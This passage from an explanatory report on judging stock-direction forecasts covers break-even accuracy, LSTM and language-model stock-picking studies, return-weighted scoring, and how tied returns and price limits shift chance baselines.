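The most serious limit is the small number of long-horizon windows. Ten years of trading contain fewer than 20 separate 128-day periods, and adding stocks helps less than it seems to because their prices tend to rise and fall together. The results are strong evidence against the 80 percent claim, since a rule with no skill would have scored higher than the model under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence that fine-tuning makes TimesFM worse than the always-up rule, and a test of this size could miss a small directional skill at six months.

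## Daily forecasts for large US stocks and their profit after costs

*Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions* (Fischer and Krauss, 2017; published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2018) scored 115,000 daily forecasts for large US stocks against a target that removes market drift. By contrast, the 80 percent claim for TimesFM rested on about 45 forecasts in a market that mostly rose. Fischer and Krauss's forecasts were only 54.3 percent accurate, but on paper an investor who followed them would have earned 0.26 percent a day after costs. Essentially all of that profit came before 2010.

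### Ranking stocks against the day's median

Fischer and Krauss studied S&P 500 companies from December 1992 to October 2015. They used the index's membership at the time, so companies that later failed or left the index stayed in the data. Each day they split the roughly 500 stocks into two classes, those with returns at or above the median and those below it. Half the stocks fall into each class every day, so always predicting the same class scores 50 percent whether the market rises or falls.

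Their main model was an LSTM, the sequence-reading neural network described in the previous section. Its only input was a stock's last 240 daily returns, and it output the probability that the stock would beat the median the next day. They trained it on 750 days (about three years), used it for the next 250 days, moved forward a year and repeated the process 23 times. Each day they bought the ten stocks with the highest probability, sold short the ten with the lowest, and closed every position a day later.

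The 54.3 percent accuracy is for those 20 stocks, not all 500. The chance rate is still 50 percent, even if the network tends to pick a particular kind of stock. For example, if volatile stocks beat the median only 48 percent of the time, buying ten of them at random would be right 48 percent of the time and shorting ten at random would be right 52 percent of the time, which averages to 50 percent.

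Fischer and Krauss assumed a cost of 0.05 percent for each purchase or sale. Opening and closing a position therefore costs 0.10 percent, and replacing both the bought and the shorted stocks every day costs 0.20 percent a day. The table shows the LSTM's results for portfolios of different sizes.

| Stocks bought and sold short each day | Accuracy | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs |
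|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 54.3% | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| 50 and 50 | 52.7% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 100 and 100 | 52.1% | 0.17% | −0.03% |
| 200 and 200 | 51.4% | 0.10% | −0.10% |

The after-cost figures in the last three rows subtract 0.20 percent, which overstates the cost if some stocks stay in the portfolio from one day to the next. Accuracy and profit follow the same order, and both were highest for the stocks about which the network was most confident.

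### The binomial test on 115,000 picks

Twenty picks on each of 5,750 trading days make 115,000 forecasts, of which about 62,400 were correct. Random guessing would get 57,500 right on average, with a standard deviation of 170. The actual count is 29 standard deviations above that average, and Fischer and Krauss computed the probability of doing so well by chance as 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

That figure assumes independent forecasts, and the 20 picks of a single day are probably not independent. The network held unusually many technology stocks around 2000 and financial stocks in 2008 and 2009, and stocks in one industry tend to move together. In the worst case, all 20 picks of a day would be right or wrong together, leaving 5,750 independent observations. The accuracy would still be 6.5 standard deviations above 50 percent, which is too far to be explained by chance.

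Fischer and Krauss also tested the returns directly by simulating 100,000 investors who randomly picked ten stocks to buy and ten to sell short on each of the 5,750 days. The best of these investors averaged 0.05 percent a day before costs, about a ninth of the network's return.

The binomial test cannot show whether the forecasts are worth trading on. The 200-stock portfolio's accuracy of 52.1 percent over 1.15 million forecasts is 45 standard deviations above chance if those forecasts are independent. That is stronger evidence of skill than for the 20-stock portfolio, yet the larger portfolio loses money after costs.

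### Break-even accuracy

The accuracy that a trader needs depends on the size of the moves and the cost of trading. Suppose every correct trade gains m, every wrong one loses m, and opening and closing a position costs c. With accuracy p, the average profit per trade is

$$pm - (1-p)m - c = (2p-1)m - c,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2m}.$$

If a stock moves 1 percent in either direction and trading costs 0.1 percent, a trader must be right more than 55 percent of the time to make a profit. Without costs, the threshold would be 50 percent.

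This formula accounts for most of Fischer and Krauss's results. Their network tended to pick volatile stocks. Over the 20 days before a trade, daily returns had a standard deviation of 3.2 percent for the ten stocks it bought and 3.6 percent for the ten it sold short, compared with 2.0 percent for the average stock. If returns follow a normal distribution, the average move is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 2.7 percent for these stocks. At 54.3 percent accuracy, each position should then earn 0.086 × 2.7, or 0.23 percent. Buying one stock and shorting another should earn 0.47 percent, close to the 0.46 percent in the simulation. The break-even accuracy is 51.9 percent, 2.4 points below the network's.

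In the portfolio of 100 and 100 stocks, the typical move is smaller, about 1.75 percent. That raises the break-even accuracy to 52.9 percent, above the network's 52.1 percent.

Holding a position for longer also lowers the accuracy needed to break even, because price moves grow with roughly the square root of time while the cost of a trade stays the same. If a typical one-day move is 1 percent, a typical move over 21 trading days is about 4.6 percent, and break-even accuracy falls from 55 to 51.1 percent. But a trader who holds for a month makes far fewer independent forecasts in a year, so it takes much longer to find out whether the accuracy comes from skill or luck.

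Gains and losses are rarely the same size. If a correct trade gains g on average and a wrong one loses l, the break-even accuracy becomes

$$p > \frac{l + c}{g + l}.$$

| Average gain | Average loss | Accuracy | Profit per trade before costs | Break-even accuracy, no costs | Break-even accuracy, 0.1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 70% | −0.10% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 40% | +0.20% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

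The trader in the first row loses money despite being right far more often than almost any forecaster of stock returns. The second trader is usually wrong but makes money.

Fischer and Krauss's benchmark models show much smaller differences of this kind. A random forest and an ordinary neural network were almost equally accurate, at just under 54 percent, and their forecasts did not differ significantly in a Diebold–Mariano test. After costs, the random forest earned 0.23 percent a day and the neural network 0.12 percent. Logistic regression was 52.2 percent accurate and earned 0.06 percent a day, which was not significantly different from zero.

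### Where the profit came from and when it stopped

The network had mostly learned to trade on price reversals. The ten stocks it bought had fallen by 4.1 percent on average over the previous five days, and the ten it sold short had risen by 4.5 percent. Researchers had documented since 1990 that such moves tend to partly reverse over the following days. Fischer and Krauss also tested the simple rule of buying the ten stocks with the worst five-day returns and selling short the ten with the best. It earned 0.23 percent a day before costs, half as much as the network, and 0.03 percent after costs.

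Profits fell sharply over time. Fischer and Krauss calculated the cumulative profit, after costs, from keeping one dollar invested each day. The LSTM made more than 11 dollars from 1993 to 2000 and about 4 dollars from 2001 to 2009. From 2010 to October 2015, it roughly broke even, while the random forest lost more than a dollar. The LSTM's forecasts still had some skill in this last period, and were more accurate than the random forest's in almost every year, but the gains only roughly covered trading costs.

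Fischer and Krauss suggest that the strategy was profitable in the 1990s because nobody could use it yet. The LSTM design dates from 1997, and the hardware that made it practical arrived about a decade later. The opportunity shrank as similar methods spread among professional traders. The simulation therefore partly measures what an investor could have earned with tools from a later decade.

The early profits are probably too high for other reasons as well. Until 1997 the New York Stock Exchange quoted most shares in steps of an eighth of a dollar. On a 40-dollar share, a one-step gap between the buying and selling prices makes a round trip cost 0.31 percent, three times what Fischer and Krauss assumed. With moves of 2.7 percent, this cost alone would raise the break-even accuracy to 55.8 percent.

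The simulation also buys each stock at the same closing price that the network needs for its forecast, which can inflate the profit of a reversal strategy. If the last trade of the day is a sale at the lower quoted price, the stock seems to have fallen, and the next day's close will often seem to be a recovery. The strategy then records a gain that no investor could have collected.

The random forest's exceptional profits in 2008, during the financial crisis, raise a similar doubt because short selling was then difficult and expensive. US regulators banned it for several hundred financial stocks for three weeks that autumn.

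### What later studies found

Replications find fairly consistently that these models can beat 50 percent accuracy, but they differ much more on the economic value of doing so. *Forecasting directional movements of stock prices for intraday trading* (2020), the replication closest to the original, reports daily returns before costs of 0.41 percent for the LSTM and 0.39 percent for a random forest when the models use only closing-price returns. With several inputs for each day, the returns rose to 0.64 and 0.54 percent. *Long Short-Term Memory Neural Network for Financial Time Series* (2022) applied the same median split to the 30 leading Stockholm stocks and combined the predictions of several LSTMs by voting. Its portfolios had higher returns and lower volatility than a random portfolio or one that held all the stocks.

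In the most thorough re-examination, *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, Döbelt (2026) repeated Fischer and Krauss's design on S&P 500 data up to December 2024, with 27 one-year test periods. Döbelt broadly reproduced the accuracy but not the daily returns, even for the years that the two studies share. The basic LSTM had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.39, compared with the 5.8 before costs and 2.3 after costs that Fischer and Krauss reported. Part of the gap arises because Döbelt's tests start in 1998 and miss five of the best years.

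After 2008, all three models that Döbelt followed year by year earned less than 0.1 percent a day on average, except in 2020, when the pandemic made markets turbulent. That would not cover the 0.20 percent a day that Fischer and Krauss assumed for costs. Döbelt assumed only 0.02 percent for each purchase or sale, a figure meant for large institutions. Even with these lower costs, the basic LSTM and the random forest had lower average returns after costs than an investor who held the market. Accuracy also declined, and the random forest's was below 50 percent in 2021.

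In the original study, the 240-day input sequences for the first test days include returns from the training period. Döbelt described this as data leakage and shortened the sequences to 60 days to avoid it. The overlap is unlikely to explain the missing profits, however, because leakage inflates results when a model learns something that nobody could have known at the time, and an investor would already have known these returns when making the forecast.

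One of Döbelt's own models used economic data such as oil prices and interest rates as well as stock returns. It was significantly more accurate than the random forest (p = 0.044), but its annual Sharpe ratio was about half as high (0.27 compared with 0.53).

Macrosynergy's *Directional predictability of daily equity returns* summarises a 2018 study by Janis Becker and Christian Leschinski of 30 large US stocks from 2004 to 2017. Their best model, a logistic regression, was right 51.99 percent of the time, against 50.86 percent for the most accurate simple benchmark. Their trading strategy was still profitable after subtracting the actual gap between buying and selling prices. It paired the stock most likely to rise with the one least likely to, the second most likely with the second least, and so on, and traded only the pairs whose probabilities differed by enough. By the break-even formula,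 an accuracy of 52 percent covers a cost of 0.04 percent if moves are 1 percent, so small profits are plausible for very liquid stocks. The strategy also skipped some trades, and accuracy over all forecasts is a poor guide to accuracy on the ones a trader acts on.

### Weighting forecasts by the size of the return

Two forecasts can be equally accurate even if one errs mostly on small moves and the other mostly on large ones. Jordà and Taylor (2011), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, illustrate this with an asset whose return is −2, −1, +1 or +2 percent, each with equal probability. An investor can choose between two signals. Signal A gives the exact return when the move is 1 percent, but adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 when the move is 2 percent. Signal B is exact on 2 percent moves and noisy on 1 percent moves. The investor buys when the signal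 is positive and sells short when it is negative.

The noise is much larger than the true return. When the true return is +2, signal A is positive if the noise exceeds −2, which is 0.2 standard deviations below zero. That happens 57.9 percent of the time. Signal A's accuracy is therefore the average of 100 and 57.9 percent, or 79.0 percent. When the true return is +1, signal B is positive 54.0 percent of the time, so its accuracy is 77.0 percent.

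The ranking of the two signals reverses when they are compared by profit. Signal A earns 1 percent on every small move. On large moves it gains 2 percent 57.9 percent of the time and loses 2 percent otherwise, averaging 0.32 percent. Its overall average is 0.66 percent per trade. Signal B earns 2 percent on every large move and averages 0.08 percent on small ones, for an overall average of 1.04 percent per trade.

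Jordà and Taylor's remedy starts from a curve they call the correct classification frontier. Suppose the investor buys whenever the signal exceeds some cut-off and sells short otherwise. A low cut-off catches nearly all the rises but few of the falls, and a high one does the opposite. The frontier plots the share of rises the investor bought against the share of falls the investor sold short, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. This area equals the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen rise than for a randomly chosen fall.

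The return-weighted version counts money instead of cases. With r for the return and δ for the signal, the two shares become

$$TP^*(c) = \frac{\sum_{r_t>0,\ \delta_t>c} r_t}{\sum_{r_t>0} r_t}, \qquad TN^*(c) = \frac{\sum_{r_t<0,\ \delta_t<c} |r_t|}{\sum_{r_t<0} |r_t|}.$$

The first measure is how much of the money available from rises the investor captured, as a share of the total, and the second is the same share for falls. A 2 percent move counts twice as much as a 1 percent move.

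| | Signal A (exact on ±1) | Signal B (exact on ±2) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Area under the frontier | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Return-weighted accuracy | 72.0% | 84.7% |
| Return-weighted area | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Profit per trade | 0.66% | 1.04% |

The root mean squared error, a standard measure of the size of forecast errors, does not distinguish between the two signals. The less profitable signal scores slightly better on accuracy and the ordinary area, but the more profitable one scores much better on both return-weighted measures.

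Return-weighted accuracy, w, is the total size of the correctly forecast moves divided by the total size of all moves. If M is the average size of a move and c is again the trading cost, the average profit per trade is exactly (2w − 1)M − c. This is the earlier break-even formula with w in place of p, and it holds however unequal the gains and losses are. The trader who was right 70 percent of the time and lost money had a return-weighted accuracy of 43.8 percent, while the one who was right 40 percent of the time had 57.1 percent.

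Ordinary accuracy is good enough when a forecaster is equally likely to be right about large and small moves. In that case, w equals p on average, and accuracy measures profit before costs up to a constant. A few extreme days can dominate a return-weighted score, so it needs more data than accuracy to be equally reliable. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* recommends a related score that also uses the sign and size of the realised move.

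### Evidence that direction is a good guide to profit

Directional accuracy looks like a much better guide to profit than measures of error size. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why companies pay for professional forecasts that seem no better than naive ones. They found only very weak relationships between conventional error measures and the profits that the forecasts would have produced. According to The Economics Network's teaching guide *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, they also found that profit had a stronger and more significant relationship with directional accuracy. A follow-up on the cost of professional forecasts, *Professional economic forecasts* (1995), describes directional accuracy as highly correlated with profits for interest rates.

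The Economics Network explains the result with an extreme example. A variable rises by 0.5 in every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5, and another always predicts a rise of 100.5. The first has a mean squared error of 1 and the second 10,000. But an investor who trades on the first forecast loses every time, while one who trades on the second always wins.

Jordà and Taylor found that several well-known signals for US shares produced consistently profitable trades out of sample when they judged the signals by the direction of the trade. Earlier research had judged the same signals by squared error and found that they did not help to forecast returns.

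These findings are compatible with the example of signals A and B. Leitch and Tanner compared forecasts of interest rates, so all their forecasters faced the same moves. Differences in accuracy will then track differences in profit unless some forecasters are systematically better at large moves than others, which is how signals A and B were constructed to differ. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable first measure for ranking forecasters of a single series, and much better than squared error. It is less reliable for comparing strategies that choose among hundreds of stocks, because each strategy picks different stocks, with moves of different sizes.

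### Language models picking Spanish stocks

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a study for Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four large language models that can search the web: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked each model to score the 35 stocks in Spain's IBEX-35 index by how likely they were to beat the index that month. They simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest.

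The study used three kinds of prompt. The simple prompt asked only for scores. The structured prompt specified twelve financial measures and their weights. In the third, labelled chain-of-thought in the study, people reviewed the structured answers and made the models correct errors such as outdated figures and faulty arithmetic. The table shows averages across the four models.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Monthly return in excess of the index | Monthly information ratio |
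|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55.4% | 0.35% | 0.06 |
| Structured | 57.9% | 2.24% | 0.58 |
| Chain-of-thought, with human review | 57.1% | 3.04% | 0.68 |

The information ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Excess return rose sixfold as accuracy rose 2.5 points, then rose further as accuracy fell slightly.

ChatGPT was right 56.9 percent of the time with the simple prompt, but its portfolio trailed the index by 0.72 percent a month. With human review its accuracy was lower, at 54.3 percent, yet its portfolio beat the index by 3.0 percent a month. Ten months of forecasts for 35 stocks make 350 forecasts, of which 199 were correct with the simple prompt and 190 with human review. In a binomial test against 50 percent accuracy, the simple prompt's result is significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.006), while the human-reviewed result narrowly misses it (p =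 0.06).

This can happen because accuracy counts all 35 stocks equally, while the portfolio holds only the ten with extreme scores and earns more from large moves. A 50% baseline may also be wrong, because Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compare each stock with the index, not with the median stock as Fischer and Krauss did. If a few large companies drive the index up, most stocks underperform it, and a forecast that always predicted underperformance would be right more than half the time.

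Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk acknowledge that ten months is a short test. With the structured prompt, ChatGPT's monthly accuracy ranged from 34 to 71 percent. The differences in return between prompts are too uncertain to establish that a particular prompt is worth 3 percent a month, but they do show that accuracy did not predict which portfolios would do well.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

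Like the pre-trained forecasting models discussed earlier, a language model may have learned about the test period in training, and splitting the researcher's own data by date does not prevent this. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk avoided the problem by running their test live, forecasting each month before it happened, so no training data could contain the outcome. A smaller problem is that the human reviews could continue after the first trading day of the month, when the simulated portfolios started. The reviewers and models were supposed to use only earlier information, but both could have seen a few days of the prices they were forecasting. This matters more because the prompts with human review had the highest returns.

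Sodha (2025), in *When Reasoning Fails*, instead ran a historical test on Indian stocks, using data from 2019 onwards. Sodha split the data strictly by date and kept future information out of the inputs. However, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5 may still have learned about part of the test period in training, because OpenAI released them in 2024 and 2025, after that part had ended. Any such leak seems to have helped little and cannot easily explain the poor results. None of the models ranked stocks significantly better than ridge regression, a simple linear method, which also had the highest Sharpe ratio after costs. The version of gpt-5 that reasoned before answering came last, with a negative Sharpe ratio.

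### Classifiers that lost money without fees

High costs do not always explain why an apparently accurate model loses money. In *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets*, Fayyaz, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) trained three standard classifiers on Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2025 to forecast whether the price would be higher three days later. One version of the data had a new observation each time a certain dollar value of Bitcoin had been traded. A random forest trained on these observations lost 45.3 percent over 13,559 trades, and it still lost 40.2 percent with fees set to zero.

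The three classifiers were between 47.5 and 48.0 percent accurate, so they could not have made a profit even without fees if gains and losses were of similar size. The random forest forecast a rise only 7 percent of the time, although Bitcoin's price rose in 52 percent of cases and increased about fourteenfold over the period. Fayyaz and colleagues think the models had learned that recent moves tend to reverse, and so kept forecasting falls in a rising market.

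They describe the models as anti-predictive, meaning worse than chance, but the forecasts seem to have contained roughly no information, and the losses came from nearly always betting on falling prices. Under the Pesaran–Timmermann benchmark from the previous section, a forecaster with no information who says "up" 7 percent of the time, in a market that rises 52 percent of the time, will be right in 0.07 × 0.52 + 0.93 × 0.48, or 48.3 percent of cases, which is almost the observed accuracy.

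Reversing every trade turned the random forest's loss of 45.3 percent into a gain of 52.9 percent. Fayyaz and colleagues warn against reading this gain as skill, since the reversed model bet on a rise almost all the time and so profited for the same reason as the always-up rule.

Other versions of their data showed the more familiar pattern of accuracy above 50 percent without profit. A random forest was right 52.7 percent of the time on observations that each ended once the price had moved through a set range, but its annual Sharpe ratio was −1.53. On hourly data, accuracy was 53.9 percent and the annual Sharpe ratio was −0.04 over 7,619 trades.

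## Ten return classes: how ties and boundaries set the chance level

A forecaster can also predict which tenth of the market a stock's return will fall in. Ranking stocks against each other removes market drift, as Fischer and Krauss's median split did, and with ten equal classes every rule that ignores the individual stock would be right 10 percent of the time. Real classes are not quite equal, because a boundary cannot separate stocks with exactly the same return. These ties shift the chance level by a fraction of a percentage point for monthly US returns, but on a day of steep losses in China they could put most of the market into one class.

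### Building the classes

Bai and Pukthuanthong (2020), in *Machine Learning Classification Methods and Portfolio Allocation*, collected 3,342,486 monthly returns of 26,302 common stocks on the three main US exchanges, from January 1963 to December 2019. The figures here come from their January 2021 draft. The sample averages about 4,890 stocks a month.

Each month, Bai and Pukthuanthong ranked the stocks by return and split the ranking into ten classes at every tenth percentile. Class 1 holds the worst returns and class 10 the best. A return exactly on a boundary goes into the higher class, so class 6 contains returns at or above the 50th percentile and below the 60th. They note that this makes the classes slightly unequal. Over the whole sample, each class holds between 9.84 and 10.16 percent of the returns.

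### Six baselines

Bai and Pukthuanthong compared six simple rules on returns from 1992 to 2019, with 1963 to 1991 as the training period. They simulated each rule 10,000 times on samples of 4,886 returns, about the size of an average month, and reported the differences in average accuracy. Uniform guessing among ten classes scores 10 percent on average, so adding the reported differences to 10 percent gives the average accuracy of the other rules.

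| Rule | Accuracy, 1992–2019 |
|---|---|
| Guess each class with equal probability | 10.00% |
| Guess in proportion to the class shares of 1963–1991 | 10.00% |
| Guess in proportion to the class shares of 1992–2019 | 10.00% |
| Always name the largest class of 1963–1991 | 10.04% |
| Always name the largest class of 1992–2019 | 10.05% |
| Persistence rule | 12.01% |

The strictest of the five rules that ignore the individual stock always predicts the largest class in the test period. The expected accuracy of any rule that treats all stocks alike, including proportional guessing, is a weighted average of the test-period class shares, so it cannot exceed the largest share. A model whose accuracy exceeds that share by more than chance would explain has therefore beaten all such rules.

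Hindsight adds only about 0.02 points to this baseline here, and the simulation found no significant difference between the two largest-class rules (p = 0.11). Bai and Pukthuanthong also give an economic reason for the choice. If prices already reflect all available information, investors may know how returns are distributed but cannot tell where in that distribution each stock will fall.

Always predicting the largest class gives an accuracy of 10.16 percent over all 57 years. The largest class is class 7 in the draft's text, but in its tables class 8 has 10.16 percent and class 7 has 10.13 percent.

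The persistence rule scores 11.7 percent over the whole sample. Its score can exceed the largest class share because the rule uses each stock's own history. Bai and Pukthuanthong call it the martingale benchmark, after the idea that the best forecast of a future price is today's price, but that idea does not imply that a stock will keep its place in the ranking. If monthly ranks were independent, persistence would score about 10 percent.

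Most of the extra accuracy comes from volatile stocks. A stock in the bottom class stays there the next month 17.4 percent of the time and moves to the top class 17.8 percent of the time. Judging by Bai and Pukthuanthong's table of these transitions, a better simple rule is to predict the class that most often follows the current one, such as class 10 after class 1 and class 1 after class 10. With classes of equal size, this rule would be right about 12.7 percent of the time, a percentage point more than persistence. That figure benefits from some hindsight, because the table covers the years being predicted.

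### Where tied stocks go

Suppose that 42 of 100 stocks fall, 18 are unchanged and 40 rise. The unchanged stocks occupy places 43 to 60 in the ranking, and the boundary between classes 5 and 6 lies among them, after place 50. The boundary return is therefore zero, and all 18 stocks go to the same side.

| Boundary rule | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 | Always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
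| Ties go to the higher class | 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 18% |
| Ties go to the lower class | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20% |

The other six classes hold ten stocks each under both rules. A forecaster who knows nothing about any company can thus score almost twice the nominal 10 percent, and a researcher who uses 10 percent as the baseline will mistake the excess for skill.

Which classes are affected changes with the market. If 20 of 100 stocks fall, 18 are unchanged and 62 rise, the unchanged stocks occupy places 21 to 38. With ties going to the higher class, class 3 is empty and class 4 holds 20 stocks. These distortions partly cancel over many months, which is one reason Bai and Pukthuanthong's overall shares are so close to 10 percent.

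The class shares also give a rough idea of how common ties are. Without ties, the running total of the shares would be almost exactly 10, 20, 30 percent and so on. Each group of tied stocks that moves up across a boundary lowers the running total there.

| Class | Share of returns | Running total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.96% | 9.96% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9.96% | 19.92% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 9.88% | 29.80% | 0.20 |
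| 4 | 9.84% | 39.64% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 9.91% | 49.55% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 10.08% | 59.63% | 0.37 |
| 7 | 10.13% | 69.76% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 10.16% | 79.92% | 0.08 |
| 9 | 10.04% | 89.96% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.03% | 99.99% | (rounding) |

The shortfall is largest at the middle boundary and shrinks towards both ends. Unchanged stocks would produce this pattern, because a return of zero usually falls near the middle of the ranking. The average return is about −1.1 percent in class 5 and +1.2 percent in class 6.

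The shortfalls add up to 1.86 points. Suppose z percent of stocks have a return of exactly zero each month, and their position in the ranking is random. For z below 10, these stocks straddle a boundary with probability z/10, and when they do, an average of z/2 percent of all stocks move up. The expected total is z²/20, which equals 1.86 when z is about 6. This suggests that about 6 percent of monthly returns were exactly zero. The true average is probably somewhat lower, because months with many ties count disproportionately and some ties occur at other returns.

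Ties seem to have become rarer, since the largest class held 10.3 percent of returns in 1963–1991 but about 10.05 percent in 1992–2019. Finer price steps are a likely reason. When US exchanges quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, the smallest possible move in a $10 share was 1.25 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for one-cent steps. Unchanged prices are more common in daily than in monthly data, because the typical daily move is smaller and the price step is the same.

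### Price limits

Chinese exchanges limit a stock's daily move to 10 percent in either direction for most stocks on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and to 20 percent on ChiNext and STAR, two boards for younger companies. When many stocks close at the same limit, their returns are nearly equal, which creates ties at the ends of the ranking, where a long-short portfolio chooses its stocks.

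If 14 of 100 stocks close at the upper limit with exactly equal returns, the boundary between classes 9 and 10 falls among them. When ties go to the higher class, class 10 holds 14 stocks and class 9 holds 6. If 14 stocks instead tie at the lower limit, the same rule leaves class 1 empty and puts 20 stocks in class 2.

| 14 of 100 stocks close at | Ties go to the higher class | Ties go to the lower class |
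|---|---|---|
| The upper limit | 6 in class 9, 14 in class 10 | 20 in class 9, none in class 10 |
| The lower limit | None in class 1, 20 in class 2 | 14 in class 1, 6 in class 2 |

Under Bai and Pukthuanthong's rule, the worst class, class 1, would be empty on a day like this. If a model correctly forecast which stocks would crash and put them in class 1, all of those forecasts would be scored as wrong.

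Limit closes are uncommon on ordinary days but cluster on extreme ones. On 3 February 2020, when trading resumed after a holiday extended because of COVID-19, more than 2,500 Chinese stocks, most of the market, fell by their daily limit. If 65 of 100 stocks close at the lower limit and ties go to the higher class, classes 1 to 6 are empty and class 7 holds 70 stocks. Predicting class 7 for every stock would then be right 70 percent of the time.

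Returns at a limit differ slightly because the exchanges round the limit price to the nearest 0.01 yuan. A stock that closed at 7.53 yuan can rise to 8.28, a gain of 9.96 percent, while one that closed at 7.57 can rise to 8.33, a gain of 10.04 percent. Software that ranks stocks by calculated return will put the second above the first. The classes are then equal in size, but rounding decides which of the capped stocks enter the top class. Researchers can avoid this by checking each closing price against that day's limit price and treating all stocks at the limit as tied. Even then, a stock at a 20 percent limit will outrank one at a 10 percent limit, so membership of the top class depends partly on where a company is listed.

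Daily price limits can also make the persistence rule more accurate. If good news justifies a 15 percent rise and the limit is 10 percent, the rest of the rise may come the next day, and the stock may be in the top class on both days.

### Remedies that keep ten classes

One remedy is to break ties at random. In the example with 18 unchanged stocks, a random draw sends 8 of them to class 5 and 10 to class 6. All ten classes then hold ten stocks, and the chance level is exactly 10 percent. But the labels contain noise that nobody can forecast. Even someone who knew every return in advance could do no better than 92 percent accuracy, by naming class 6 for all 18 unchanged stocks and getting 10 of them right.

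The draw that breaks ties must be random. Some software breaks ties by row order in the data file, which may follow company codes or listing dates. A model could then learn to predict the file order and appear to predict returns.

Sharing a tied stock between classes gives the same chance level without depending on a single random draw. Each unchanged stock counts as 8/18 of a member of class 5 and 10/18 of a member of class 6, so a forecast of class 6 for that stock scores 0.56, which is the average score over all possible random draws. The binomial test is no longer exact, because some forecasts are partly right. It is slightly cautious, since partial scores vary no more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. Sharing works well for scoring, but many classifiers take a single label for each training case, so random draws are easier for training them.

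A researcher who already has unequal classes can keep them and compute the baseline separately for each period. In the two example months above, the largest classes are class 6 with 18 stocks and class 4 with 20. Pooling the 200 cases makes class 4 the largest overall, with 30 stocks, and gives a baseline of 15 percent. Predicting the largest class in each month gives 38 correct out of 200, or 19 percent.

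In Bai and Pukthuanthong's data, if the ties in each month crossed only one boundary, the month's largest class exceeded 10 percent by the share of stocks that moved up. These excesses average 1.86 points, which would put the month-by-month baseline at about 11.9 percent instead of 10.16. Their models were right 15 to 16 percent of the time, so ties cannot account for their accuracy.

The month-by-month baseline is stricter than necessary. To follow it, a forecaster would have to know in advance which class the unchanged stocks would be in, and that depends on how many stocks fall during the month. It is best used as a safety check, because ties alone cannot explain the score of a model that beats it.

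### A "no change" class

Another approach is to give small moves their own class. This is standard in research on very short-term forecasts, which use the limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The mid-price is halfway between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. The tick is the smallest step by which a price can change, which is one cent for most US shares. Over a fraction of a second the mid-price often does not move, and with only two classes every such case would have to be forecast as a rise or a fall.

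The threshold that separates "no change" from a rise or fall determines the share of cases in each class. If price moves follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a threshold of 0.43 standard deviations puts a third of the cases in each class. A threshold of one standard deviation puts 68 percent in the middle class, so always forecasting no change would be right 68 percent of the time.

Researchers set the threshold in different ways. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023), a benchmark study, compares the current mid-price with its average over the forecast horizon and applies a fixed threshold to the change. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) chooses the threshold that balances the classes, which makes the chance level about one third as long as the test data resemble the data used to set the threshold. *LOBERT*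 (2025), a model trained on order-book messages, uses a threshold that grows with the horizon because typical moves grow too. The threshold is zero ticks at 10 messages, 0.232 at 50 and 0.332 at 100.

*Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) uses the same one-tick threshold for 15 Nasdaq stocks from 2017 to 2019. A move of at least one cent counts as up or down, and anything smaller as stable. The horizons are 10, 50 and 100 order book updates. At the average pace of the test data, 100 updates take about 3.5 seconds for Bank of America and 16 seconds for Goldman Sachs. The table shows the class shares for four of the stocks.

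| Stock | Stable, 10 updates | Largest class, 10 updates | Stable, 100 updates | Largest class, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 94.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| Verizon | 78.8% | 78.8% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Apple | 39.3% | 39.3% | 10.5% | 44.9% |
| Goldman Sachs | 36.4% | 36.4% | 4.6% | 47.7% |

The same one-cent rule produces a chance level anywhere from 34 to 94 percent. One cent was a much larger fraction of a Bank of America share, at roughly $30 in those years, than of a Goldman Sachs share, at roughly $200. For Verizon, the three classes are almost equal in size at 100 updates. An accuracy of 70 percent would be excellent there, but for Bank of America at 10 updates it would be far worse than always forecasting no change. That constant forecast scores only 0.32 on the macro F1 score that Fu and colleagues used.

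Unequal classes also affect training. Briola and colleagues trained on equal numbers of up, down and stable cases, at most 5,000 of each per day, but tested on all cases in their natural proportions. Without an adjustment, a model trained this way will forecast rare moves more often than is best for its accuracy on Bank of America, even if it has learned something useful about them.

### From class scores to trades

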